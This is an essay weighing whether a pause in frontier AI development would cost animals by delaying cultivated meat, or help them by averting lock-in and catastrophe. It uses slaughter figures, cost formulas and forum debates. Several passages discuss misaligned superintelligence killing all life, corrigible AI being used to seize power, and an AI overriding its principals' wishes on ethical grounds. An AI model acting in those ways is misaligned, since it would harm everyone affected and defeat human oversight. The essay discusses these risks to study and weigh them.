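# Animal Advocates, Alternative Proteins and the Case for Pausing AI

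## What the two movements want and where they collide

Animal advocates campaign against factory farming, the practice of raising large numbers of animals in crowded conditions to produce meat, milk and eggs cheaply. AI safety advocates work to keep very capable AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. The two groups overlap. Many people in both came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and working time can do the most good, and the groups share donors, conferences and a web forum. They have had little to disagree about, but that may change because some animal advocates hope AI will soon make meat without animals cheap, while many AI safety advocates want to slow or halt development of the AI systems that might make that possible.

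### Animals killed for food, and the products meant to replace them

People slaughtered 87,896,729,120 land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Faunalytics compiles the figures for animal advocates from country-by-country data gathered by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), which has 2024 as its latest year. The total rose by about 1.85% over 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined. The total is less precise than it looks because reporting for some species is patchy. It also leaves out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, as Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes.

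Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight. Production of aquatic animals reached about 195 million tonnes in 2024, including about 103 million from farms, according to a summary of the FAO's 2026 fisheries report by JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. To estimate the number of fish, researchers divide the total weight of each species by an estimated average weight per fish. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 124 billion farmed fish for 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. Fishcount, the website with which Mood is affiliated, estimates that an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught each year between 2000 and 2019, some of them for animal feed. These are not official figures, but even the low estimate for wild fish is about twelve times the number of land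 animals. A product that replaces a tonne of chicken or small fish therefore spares far more animals than one that replaces a tonne of beef.

Alternative proteins are foods made to replace animal products. Plant-based products imitate meat, milk or eggs with ingredients from crops, such as soy or pea protein, and supermarkets have sold them for years. Cultivated meat, also called cultured, clean or lab-grown meat, is made of real animal cells. Producers take cells from an animal and put them in a bioreactor, a sterile vessel with controlled conditions. The cells grow there in a culture medium, a liquid that contains nutrients and signalling proteins called growth factors, until there is enough tissue to harvest. Fermentation uses microbes. Some companies grow a fungus and sell it as food. Others use precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes make a specific ingredient, such as a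 milk or egg protein.

### Frontier AI and the attempts to slow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present these are the large models of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A specialised model does one kind of job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, and may be built with little use of frontier systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be about as able as people across most tasks, and superintelligence would be far more able than people. There is no agreed test for either. Some writers therefore prefer the term transformative AI, which they define by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

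Advocates of a pause worry that people will not be able to control advanced AI. Developers train AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a system much more capable than its developers will do what they intend. Alignment researchers are looking for one, but they may need more years than the race between companies and countries allows. A pause is an enforced halt or slowdown of frontier AI development, meant to give them that time. Enforcement matters because a company that stops alone lets its rivals take the lead. Proposals differ widely in what they would forbid and for how long.

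In 2026 the idea reached the AI companies themselves. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. By 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused", much as racing drivers slow down under a yellow flag, although no formal agreement bound anybody. In mid-September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down their work (EconoTimes, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him.

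Outside rules could slow the work too. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler called this the most notable of the measures being prepared that would in effect pause or slow AI development. Another was a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed and other AI leaders had endorsed.

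The latest turn came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second part to his essay and Anthropic put off the pre-training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) has the details:

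- The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on security does not satisfy the company by January.
- No safety incident prompted it, according to Amodei. The company had decided to require a higher standard of safety for the next generation of models than it had yet reached.
- Dozens of engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are on their way.
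- Smaller-scale internal research goes on, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei also wants federal law to require what companies now do by choice. His proposals include risk assessments before each new training run and a regulator that could block the release of dangerous models. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The timing raises some suspicion about motives because Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days before, but delaying its own next model at least hurts the company.

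Anthropic's delay falls well short of a pause in AI development, since it is voluntary, covers one stage of work on one model, and lasts weeks. Amodei still holds that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The quotation comes from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which studies where AI development is heading. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the two countries to negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks would have to last many years to make the risk very small. If he is right, animal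 advocates have to consider a delay far longer than six weeks.

### How a pause could cost animals

The two movements collide because faster AI may bring cheap alternatives to animal products sooner, while a pause may delay them. During the delay, farms would go on raising and killing animals that the cheaper products would have spared. The hope that faster AI will help animals rests more on lower prices than on general wealth. A writer for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of farm animal work, points out that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to.

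A little arithmetic shows which quantities matter. Let *D* be the length of the delay in frontier AI, in years. Let *p* be the pass-through, the share of that delay which becomes a delay in alternative proteins, from 0 to 1. Let *s* be the displacement: the share of animal products that people stop eating because they eat an alternative instead. With *N* animals killed a year, the cost of the pause to animals is roughly

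$$D \times p \times s \times N.$$

As an illustration with invented inputs, if a pause lasts five years, pass-through is 0.2 and displacement is one tenth, the alternatives arrive one year late. With *N* at 88 billion, 8.8 billion more land animals are killed, not counting fish. The toll is close to zero if pass-through is near zero or if people will not eat the products at any price. With pass-through and displacement both near one, it reaches hundreds of billions. The formula leaves out anything else a pause might do for animals, such as preventing a catastrophe or giving attitudes time to change before powerful AI makes them hard to change, a danger known as lock-in.

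A pause's effect on alternative proteins could become a wedge issue, one that splits people who might otherwise be allies, but it has not done so yet. No animal organisation or prominent animal advocate appears to have publicly opposed a pause on the ground that it would delay alternative proteins. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem, because a pause was a remote prospect until this year and few advocates had a reason to take a position. Some may also hold the view without having published it.

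Still, several advocates who have written about both subjects lean towards caution. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, by a writer with years of paid work on farmed animals, says AI will probably speed up cultivated meat research, perhaps enough to undercut conventional meat within a few years. It also suggests that advocates could use their campaigning skills in AI safety, for example at PauseAI, a grassroots group that wants AI development halted. Michael Dickens, in *The future will be weirder than that*, says the correct choice is to stop building more advanced AI until people know how to make it safe.

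A comment under another post, *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, may help explain the lack of a quarrel. The commenter says, from personal observation, that effective altruists outside animal welfare tend to be nearly certain that transformative AI will end factory farming, while most of those who focus on animals think the risk that it will survive is unacceptably high. The commenter allows that animal advocates may be biased towards thinking their own work still matters. But if the pattern is real, the people with the strongest motive to object to a pause, because it would delay any end to factory farming that AI might bring, are also the ones who least expect AI to end it.

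### The debate of March 2026

The closest thing to a test of opinion was a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, from 23 to 29 March 2026. EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* records the statement under debate as "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". Any logged-in user could place an icon on a slider in the front-page banner, anywhere from full disagreement to full agreement, and attach a comment, as *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) explained beforehand.

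The meaning of a position on the slider was less clear. The first draft of the statement included the word "probably", which the announcement defined as a 70% chance. A reader objected that this made a sliding scale senseless, because somebody who put the chance at 60% would vote no and somebody who put it at 80% would vote yes. The organiser dropped the word. He also declined to define AGI or "goes well" because, as Tremlett (2026) told participants in *AGI & Animals*, their meaning was part of the dispute. On the first day, the slider had no labels at its ends until a user complained. On the last day, Dickens, whose estimate was about 70%, was still applying the old definition and wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle.

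The final vote leaned slightly towards disagreement. Steven Rouk, a participant who commented on the published chart in Tremlett's thread, saw "a bit of a majority" on that side, with clusters around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap at "mostly agree", so a fair number of voters were mildly hopeful but few were confident. Not all of the lowest votes expressed pessimism. Jim Buhler voted 0% because he thinks nobody has good grounds for believing either the statement or its opposite. The voters were people who chose to take part on one website, so the result cannot be taken to represent animal advocates in general.

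Two participants estimated the chance that AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for people. Aidan Kankyoku put it at about 70%. According to *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, the organiser's selection from the 18 posts written for the event, he still thought that even a 10% chance of a bad outcome for animals would be worth working to reduce. Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance of a good outcome at about 30%.

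The gap between 70% and 30% partly reflects which animals each man had in mind. Eckerström Liedholm focused particularly on wild animals, whom cheap cultivated meat would do little to help directly, while Kankyoku argued in the thread that farmed animals belong in the discussion as well. Kankyoku's 70% is therefore more relevant to the hope of ending factory farming, though it too covers much more than food. Both men were estimating what would happen to animals if AGI went well for people. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how likely that is and whether a pause would make it likelier, which the Forum did not put to a vote.

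## The argument for faster AI on behalf of animals

No prominent animal advocate appears to have published a full case against a pause, so a fair test has to assemble one from arguments that people have made for other purposes. A popular version is already in circulation. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, opened an interview with Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy by asking whether Bollard was trying to make conditions more tolerable "until AI solves this problem for us". If AI is going to solve the problem, each year of delay means another year of factory farming.

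### Why a cheaper product might succeed

People kill tens of billions of land animals, and probably even more farmed fish, for food every year. Decades of campaigning have not reduced the total, and in 2024 the number of land animals slaughtered was still growing faster than the human population. Campaigners may have prevented a steeper rise, but nothing in the totals suggests that persuasion alone will end factory farming soon.

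The meat industry's record with technology is not encouraging either. Bollard, who oversaw farm animal welfare work at Open Philanthropy, notes in a newsletter that the industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter because they made production more efficient. It largely shunned inventions that would have spared animals pain, such as in-ovo sexing, which identifies male chicks before they hatch so that hatcheries don't have to kill them.

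Switching to a cheaper product that tastes as good requires much less of people, since even a shopper who has never thought about chickens would save money. Producers might also have reasons to switch. A commenter under *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that they could avoid disease outbreaks, antibiotics and slaughterhouses.

The price could also fall a long way because cultivated meat might avoid some of the waste in raising chickens. A chicken uses much of its feed to stay alive and to grow parts that nobody eats, and only about a third of the protein in the feed ends up in meat. In an exchange on *Cultivating hope*, a Forum post about what to expect from cultivated meat, two participants therefore agree that it might at best cost around a third as much as chicken. One of them adds that getting there will be incredibly hard. The estimate covers only protein and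 leaves out sterile vessels and energy, so it is better read as a theoretical limit than as a forecast.

AI could speed up the development of alternative proteins. Farmers can use it too, but Bollard thinks the animals will always limit how efficient farming can become. Developers who start from the cells of animals, plants and fungi have more freedom, and might make food that is tastier and more nutritious than anything evolution has produced. He is nevertheless pessimistic about the near term because AI works best with large amounts of data, which alternative protein companies mostly lack or keep secret. Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, likewise find that AI could help cultivated meat a great deal, but that companies' use of it falls far short of that potential.

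### The roadmap to cultivated meat

The most direct estimate of what AI might deliver comes from a post written for the Forum's debate week in March 2026. Its author thinks there is a more than 20% chance that transformative AI will provide a technical roadmap to cultivated meat within about 15 years. With this roadmap, companies would know how to make a product that competes with farmed meat on price, taste and convenience. They would still have to build the factories, and sales would depend on whether people wanted the product.

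The author expects transformative AI to speed up research most in fields where extra intelligence produces results quickly, and cultivated meat looks like one of them. Its main obstacles are scientific and engineering problems: formulating the culture medium, designing the bioreactor, and making scaffolds, the structures on which cells form tissue. Experiments are fairly quick because the relevant cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, and an automated laboratory could run many rounds of design and testing. Teams of AI researchers could also work on separate problems at the same time. Regulation would not delay much of this work because the main regulatory barriers apply to what companies may sell.

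The point about cell division is weaker than it looks. Fast division shortens tests of a new medium in a small flask, but Moulange and McAuliffe explain that cells that thrive in a flask can fail in a large bioreactor, where their waste products are harder to remove. Testing for this requires building the large bioreactor first. The roadmap post acknowledges that energy, sterile conditions and construction will still cost money once the science is done, but predicts that an AI-driven industrial boom will make them cheap. Its main doubt is whether the same boom would also make conventional meat cheaper.

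The 20% estimate is one person's judgement and isn't based on a calculation. The author discloses that Claude and ChatGPT helped to write the post. It ends with an unexplained note that calls it "pro-Anthropic propaganda" and requests that readers not cite it as evidence. Readers can check the argument's steps regardless of who wrote them, and the estimate deserves no more trust than those steps justify.

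The author uses the estimate to advise the animal movement to save money and build capacity: skilled campaigners, policy expertise, and relationships with politicians. The post never mentions a pause, so it does not use the estimate to oppose one. It advises against spending everything now because money and capacity would achieve more once good cultivated meat exists. The author guesses that work against factory farming could become two to five times as cost-effective within five to 15 years, a return of roughly 4% to 40% a year, compared with 4% to 7% from ordinary investments.

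Those high returns apply only if the roadmap arrives. With a 20% chance of success and no change otherwise, the expected gain is a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, or roughly 1% to 12% a year. Money saved would also earn the ordinary return, so the advice may still hold after this correction, but by a much smaller margin.

The author expects today's alternative protein work to speed up progress by a negligible amount compared with what AI can do. If that is right, human researchers could not make up for the time lost to a pause in AI development, and cultivated meat would be delayed by most of the time that transformative AI was delayed.

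### Who pays for a delay

Matthew Barnett, who has argued against pausing AI in several posts and comments on the Forum, uses medicine to make the moral part of the case. If a cure for cancer arrives in 15 years instead of five, people suffer and die in the ten years between. Barnett expects advanced AI to bring many such advances, so he counts the people who would die waiting for them among the harms of a pause.

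In one worked example, he supposes that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved them all, the pause would result in 680 million preventable deaths, about 8.3% of the world's population. People alive today would be worse off on balance, because the pause would lower everyone's risk by only one percentage point.

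The example favors Barnett's side because it assumes that, without a pause, medicine would prevent every death from the first day. The answer also depends on how much a pause reduces the risk. On his figures, a pause would pass the test if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year, and one person who debated him expects more than that. Barnett accepts that his case depends in large part on the risk being low. He would reject a five-year delay that cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting one that cut it by ten.

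Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gives a fuller version of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since some 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have about 1,400, because medicine keeps everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it then raises life expectancy if

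$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. That model offers only a choice between now and never. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. For many settings he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He names the suffering of animals among the troubles of a world without superintelligence, but his models count only human lives.

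Neither Barnett nor Bostrom extends this argument to farmed animals in these writings. Much of the reasoning still applies, because a pause would postpone a technology that would prevent harm, and the harm would continue in the meantime. But the two men argue on behalf of people who are already alive and would lose years they could have had. Chickens raised for meat live only weeks, so nearly all the animals a five-year pause would affect do not exist yet, and would never exist if cultivated meat replaced farmed chicken without that delay.

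The benefit of faster AI for animals, then, is that farms would breed fewer of them into miserable lives. Anyone who counts this as a benefit cares about lives that have not begun, and so will find it hard to agree with Barnett in giving little weight to the people and animals of the distant future, whose interests may favour a pause. An advocate can reply that creating a miserable life is bad but failing to create a happy one is not. This view still supports breeding fewer chickens into misery and implies no duty to fill the future with happy people, but the advocate must still weigh future misery.

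### Putting numbers on the delay

The simple formula for the cost of a pause took it for granted that AI would deliver. A fuller version includes the chance that it will not. Let *p* now be the chance that AI delivers competitive alternatives, and let *f* be the pass-through, for which *p* stood before. The expected number of additional animals killed is

$$p \times f \times D \times N \times s,$$

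where *D* is the length of the pause in years, *N* the number of animals killed a year, and *s* the share displaced once people have had time to switch.

The speed at which people switch does not appear in the formula. Let *S(t)* be the share of animal products displaced by year *t*, rising from zero to *s*. If the alternatives arrive *d* = *f* × *D* years late, the whole curve moves to the right by *d* years, and the additional deaths are

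$$N \int_0^\infty \left[ S(t) - S(t-d) \right] dt = N \times d \times s.$$

Slow uptake therefore spreads the loss over more years without changing the total. This assumes that *N* stays constant and that the delay does not change the shape of the curve.

As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 0.2, *f* is 0.3, *D* is five years, *N* is 85 billion (slightly below the 2024 total for land animals) and *s* is 0.5. The alternatives arrive a year and a half late, and the expected number of additional animals slaughtered is about 12.8 billion, or 15% of one year's slaughter. This figure averages an 80% chance that AI does not deliver and the delay causes no additional slaughter with a 20% chance that the delay leads to about 64 billion more animals being slaughtered. Of the uncertain inputs, only *p* comes from a published estimate, the lower bound in the roadmap post. The value of *f* is a placeholder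 until there is evidence about what a pause would stop.

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result. Some matter more than others because they are much more uncertain. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their example values.

| Input | Example | Low to high | Additional animals killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI delivers (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 3.2 to 51 billion |
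| Pass-through (*f*) | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 2.1 to 38 billion |
| Length of the pause (*D*) | 5 years | 6 weeks to 20 years | 0.3 to 51 billion |
| Animals killed a year (*N*) | 85 billion | 85 to 209 billion | 12.8 to 31 billion |
| Share displaced (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.6 to 23 billion |

The high value of *N* adds 124 billion farmed fish. Six weeks is the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, treated here as if it had stopped all frontier AI development. The length of the pause affects the result most, but it is known once someone specifies a proposal. The next most important inputs are pass-through and the chance that AI produces the hoped-for advances. The estimated harm from a pause ranges from about 2.5 million animals with every input at its low value to 2.7 trillion with every input at its high value, so an advocate cannot decide whether to oppose a pause from the formula alone.

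Most published guesses at *p* and *s* together are higher than the example. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts an 80% chance that transformative AI leads to cultivated meat and gives a 40% chance that it or another animal-free method then supplies most meat, for a combined 32%. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger it replies to, put the second figure at 70%, which makes 56%. If supplying most meat meant replacing farmed meat completely, the toll of the example pause would be about 41 billion animals on the first estimate and 71 billion on the second. In *The future will be weirder than that*, Dickens goes further and sees no plausible future that has both transformative AI and factory farming. On his view the toll would approach 130 billion, yet he still favours a halt, so a high estimate of what AI could do for animals does not by itself commit anyone to opposing a pause.

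These guesses may still overstate the number of animals spared. AI powerful enough to make cultivated meat cheap would probably make farmed meat cheaper too, so a high *p* does not guarantee a high *s*. Small animals also tend to waste less of their feed, which makes their meat harder to undercut on price. The same post suggests that cultivated beef may compete on price while cultivated shrimp never does. Alternatives could then take a large share of the meat market but spare relatively few animals, because beef comes from few animals.

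### Whether a later end is good enough

If factory farming ends a year and a half later, the animals killed in the meantime gain nothing from its end. A supporter of a pause may reply that this delay is short compared with the long history of killing animals for food. But in the example, if AI delivers, the two futures eventually look the same except that farms have killed 64 billion more animals in one of them, and nothing that happens later makes up for those deaths.

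However, a five-year pause can add at most five years of slaughter, or 425 billion land animals at the example's 85 billion a year, even if AI were certain to end farming at once and the pause delayed that by the full five years. The effect of changing the chance that factory farming ever ends has no such limit, because farming might otherwise go on for centuries. The supporter's reply is therefore weak if a pause only delays the end of factory farming, and much stronger if a pause also makes that end more likely.

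## The argument for a pause on behalf of animals

Michael Dickens argues that a pause would be good for animals because the extra time could improve their long-run future, even though he does not expect factory farming to survive transformative AI.

### Problems that alignment would leave unsolved

Dickens expects a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI), one with goals its developers did not intend, to wipe out all life on Earth, including animals. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), he puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at 40%.

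*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026) argues that solving alignment would not be enough. The post lists eight other problems: misuse, AI that ignores animals, the welfare of AI systems, extreme suffering from conflict, people's gradual loss of influence, permanent mass unemployment, seizures of power, and moral error. Any one of them could ruin the future if left unsolved, so solving just one achieves less than it seems to. A pause would give people more time to work on all of them.

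Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 90% chance of solving each of the eight problems in time, and that the chances are independent. The chance of solving all eight is then about 43% (0.9^8). Guaranteeing a solution to one problem would raise this to 48%, while a pause that increased every chance to 95% would raise it to 66%. In reality, a society able to solve one of these problems is probably better placed to solve the others, so the pause would have a smaller advantage.

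In an exchange with Hannah Moulange over whether today's institutions would outlast AGI, Dickens suggested that animal activists will probably have no power after AGI, and certainly none after superintelligence. It is also too hard to predict whether such systems would be good for animals. Advocates who want to influence the outcome therefore have to do so before AGI, and a pause would give them more time to work out how.

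Dickens calls this an argument from conservatism, meaning that people should not take an irreversible step while they cannot tell where it leads. He thinks pause advocacy also does well in terms of expected value, where each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, but he finds that case harder to make. The conservative argument has an obvious weakness for farmed animals, because caution makes most sense when the present situation is tolerable, and a chicken's life in a crowded shed is not.

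He is also unsure whether campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort. A globally coordinated pause would be difficult to achieve, and working on the problems one by one might do more good for the money. But he expects a pause to be easier than solving every problem quickly without one, and he sees no clearly better option. He complains that research agendas on these problems rarely consider a pause, even to reject it.

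### How present attitudes could become permanent

Lock-in is the part of Dickens's case that bears most directly on animals. He thinks an aligned superintelligence must either have fixed values or be corrigible, meaning it obeys its masters and lets them change its goals. If its values are fixed, developers have to get its values about animals right before they build it. If it is corrigible, whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world, and he expects a small group of company or government leaders to end up in control.

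Current training methods do not reassure Dickens about fixed values. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, which lists the welfare of animals and all sentient beings among many values to weigh. Dickens guesses that a superintelligence with such a constitution would not ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it works for. He is also unsure whether anyone should want one that would, because an AI willing to act so forcefully on its own ethics could cause a catastrophe if its goals were even slightly wrong.

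Lock-in could happen before superintelligence. Taylor (2025), in *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?*, warns that early AGI systems may absorb the common view of animals as resources and quickly build it into new technologies, laws and culture. They might also install livestock management systems on millions of farms before advocates could respond. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* considers factory farming very unlikely to last into the far future, but suggests it could if somebody banned major changes to food sources early in a period of explosive AI progress and then made the ban permanent. Societies have adopted odd food rules before, such as the ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop.

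In an older Open Philanthropy newsletter, *What could AI mean for animals?*, Lewis Bollard was more sceptical. He was unsure that AGI would lock in anything, good or bad, so long as humans remained in control. People can change their minds, as they have about many other things. Dickens's worry about corrigible AI is also relevant here, because very few people may be in control.

In a footnote, Dickens concedes that a superintelligence would work out how to make cheap synthetic meat. He says the harder conflict is between people's wish for nature to exist and the suffering of wild animals. His version of lock-in is therefore a stronger reason to worry about wild animals than about farmed ones. Anyone who uses it to defend a pause on behalf of farmed animals needs a further reason to think farming would last, such as a permanent ban on synthetic meat or a lasting taste for traditional meat.

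Dickens's 70% estimate that aligned superintelligence would be good for animals also comes from a simple model. He gives a 15% chance that current alignment techniques, or extensions of them, turn out to work. He gives another 30% to futures in which people have time to solve alignment properly, either because AI progress is slow or because they decide not to build superintelligence. A deep solution might be an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more and reflected for longer. He thinks a deep solution has an 80% chance of being good for animals, and today's techniques 50%. The average, weighted by how likely each route is, is

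$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.50}{0.30 + 0.15} = 0.70.$$

The gap between 80% and 50% matters to the case for a pause because a pause is one way to get the time for a deep solution. Both figures are guesses, and he chose 50% because he saw no strong reason to go higher or lower.

### Whether people could correct mistakes later

One commenter under Dickens's post on post-alignment problems calls the choice between fixed and corrigible values a false dichotomy, because developers might build a superintelligence that refuses to help with power grabs but lets its values change through a legitimate process that requires many groups to agree. If it began with a poor view of animals, advocates could campaign to change that view, as they now campaign to change laws.

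Dickens replies that the refusal to help with power grabs would itself be a fixed value. Developers would have to specify it correctly the first time, because nobody could repair it afterwards, and he doubts that anyone knows how to specify it. This makes the middle way look difficult, though not impossible. Animals also cannot sign off on anything, so their interests would count only if some of the people in the process spoke for them. The commenter supports a pause or a large slowdown anyway.

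Another commenter argues that alignment would solve the animal problem for people who care about animals, because an AI aligned with them would care too and find the best way to help. That would leave a struggle over whose values the AI gets, which the commenter compares to a very high-stakes version of getting the right person elected president. Dickens accepts most of this argument but sees "basically zero chance" that good people would win the struggle.

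His reply is more persuasive about people's interests than about animals' interests. Most people eat meat, so a future that reflects majority opinion might treat animals no better than one that reflects the opinions of a few executives, and could even treat them worse. According to Bollard's newsletter, Sam Altman once tweeted that people will someday look back on eating meat with horror. A tweet is weak evidence of how anyone would use absolute power, but a pause that kept power widely spread would not by itself give it to people who care about animals.

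### From wild animal research to PauseAI

Holly Elmore moved from animal research to campaigning for a pause. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, helped organise effective altruism at Harvard from 2014 to 2020, and then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she began working on AI only after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Polls then showed wide support for regulating AI, which convinced her that campaigners could appeal to the public. Few of her colleagues shared her enthusiasm, and *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* describes how the work forced her to leave her job and eventually her community. She now runs PauseAI US, which seeks an international treaty.

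Holly Elmore explicitly includes animals in her motive, writing in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore* that "existential safety is every person and every animal's safety". In an appeal for votes in a Forum donation contest, she also mentions that she had often donated to the Animal Welfare Fund, PauseAI US's closest rival in the contest.

Her earlier research also gave her a more unusual reason to support a pause. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Elmore explains that biologists can infer something about what an animal feels because its brain shares an evolutionary origin with the human brain. AI systems lack that shared origin, so if they feel anything, their words may be a poor guide to whether they enjoy or hate what they do. Developers could therefore be creating minds that suffer without anyone knowing. Elmore calls this a top reason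 for her personal support, though she seldom raises it in public campaigns.

A commenter points out that a pause on more advanced systems would not stop people from running more copies of existing ones. If these weaker systems suffer a little, total suffering might rise, just as replacing beef with chicken can increase the number of animals killed. Elmore accepts that this could happen in principle, but she thinks the benefits of more time are overwhelmingly greater and that a simple demand is more persuasive. She gives an example from animal advocacy, where people understand why somebody is vegetarian but not why somebody would eat certain wild-caught fish and refuse chicken.

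Elmore also shares the view that creating a miserable life is wrong but failing to create a happy one is not. This view supports caution about new digital minds, but it also means that the chickens bred during a delay count against a pause.

### Whether human control is good for animals

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who gives priority to reducing suffering, disputes the assumption that the future will be good if people keep control of AI and bad if they lose it. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), he calls this inaccurate even as a first approximation, since people in control of advanced AI could also cause suffering on an enormous scale. He cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that AGI under human control would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AGI.

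Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, which he considers reasonable given some values and factual judgements. But he doubts that any realistic pause would clearly be beneficial and thinks most of its advocates are overconfident. He would rather see people work directly on preventing the worst outcomes, whether humans or AI systems are in charge. Relatedly, Taylor (2023) concludes in *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* that keeping AI under human control is unlikely to benefit farmed and wild animals without political will.

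Jim Buhler, who voted 0% in the Forum's debate, makes the sharpest version of this objection. He argues that animal farming exists only because people have the power to run farms. If a catastrophe took that power away, farming would end, so making the catastrophe less likely also makes future farming more likely. Even if people would eventually abolish farms, they would keep running them for some time first. On this view, AI safety work can be good for animals overall only if it helps wild animals enough to outweigh the harm to farmed ones.

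Buhler examines four ways human survival might help wild animals. People might fill other planets with happy animals, though he knows of nobody who defends this. An AI catastrophe might kill wildlife as well, but that is a loss to the animals only if their lives are worth living, which many who study the question doubt. People might deliberately improve life in the wild, but they may never care enough to try, and large interventions could backfire. People might also reduce wild animal numbers by accident and so prevent a great deal of suffering. One blogger is roughly 65% confident that human survival helps in this last way, but Buhler sees no reason to prefer that number to 37%, which would reverse the conclusion. He argues that nobody has good grounds for presuming that AI safety helps animals, though he does not claim that it harms them.

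Supporters of a pause can answer that it affects human survival and might also change how people treat animals if they survive. Dickens gives a reason to expect survival and good outcomes for animals to go together. He thinks the alignment techniques most likely to work are also the most likely to be good for animals, so the most likely futures are good for everyone or bad for everyone. But he adds that researchers put most of their effort into the less promising techniques. If people survive anyway, there is a good chance that the outcome will leave animals out.

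Others answer that animal farming will not last long enough to matter much. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* considers it unlikely that the most efficient way of making meat will still require an animal able to suffer, because a brain uses energy and does nothing to improve the meat. *My position statement*, written for the Forum's debate, adds that many people already say they want to help animals, and that AGI would give them the means to do so if it goes well. If these arguments are right, preserving farming would do harm only during a transition period. But a pause would also benefit farmed animals less, because their long-run future was never in much danger.

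### How large an improvement would justify the delay

The cost of delay in the example pause was 12.8 billion additional land animals killed in expectation. To compare this with a long-run benefit, suppose that the bad long-run outcome contains *T* more years of slaughter at the present rate than the good one. Let Δ be the amount by which a pause raises the chance of the good outcome. Using the cost-of-delay formula, the pause spares more animals than it costs if

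$$\Delta \times T \times N > p \times f \times D \times N \times s, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta > \frac{p \times f \times D \times s}{T}.$$

The number of animals killed a year, *N*, cancels out, so adding farmed fish increases both the expected harm and the expected benefit of a pause without changing the answer. In the example, the numerator is 0.15, so the pause is expected to add 0.15 years of slaughter. If *T* is 1,000 years, or 85 trillion animals, the pause reduces expected slaughter when it raises the chance of the good outcome by more than 0.00015, or 0.015 percentage points. Longer pauses, and those expected to add more slaughter, have to raise that chance by more.

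| Pause | Expected cost, in years of slaughter | Improvement needed if *T* is 1,000 years | Improvement needed if *T* is 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: five years | 0.15 | 0.015 points | 0.15 points |
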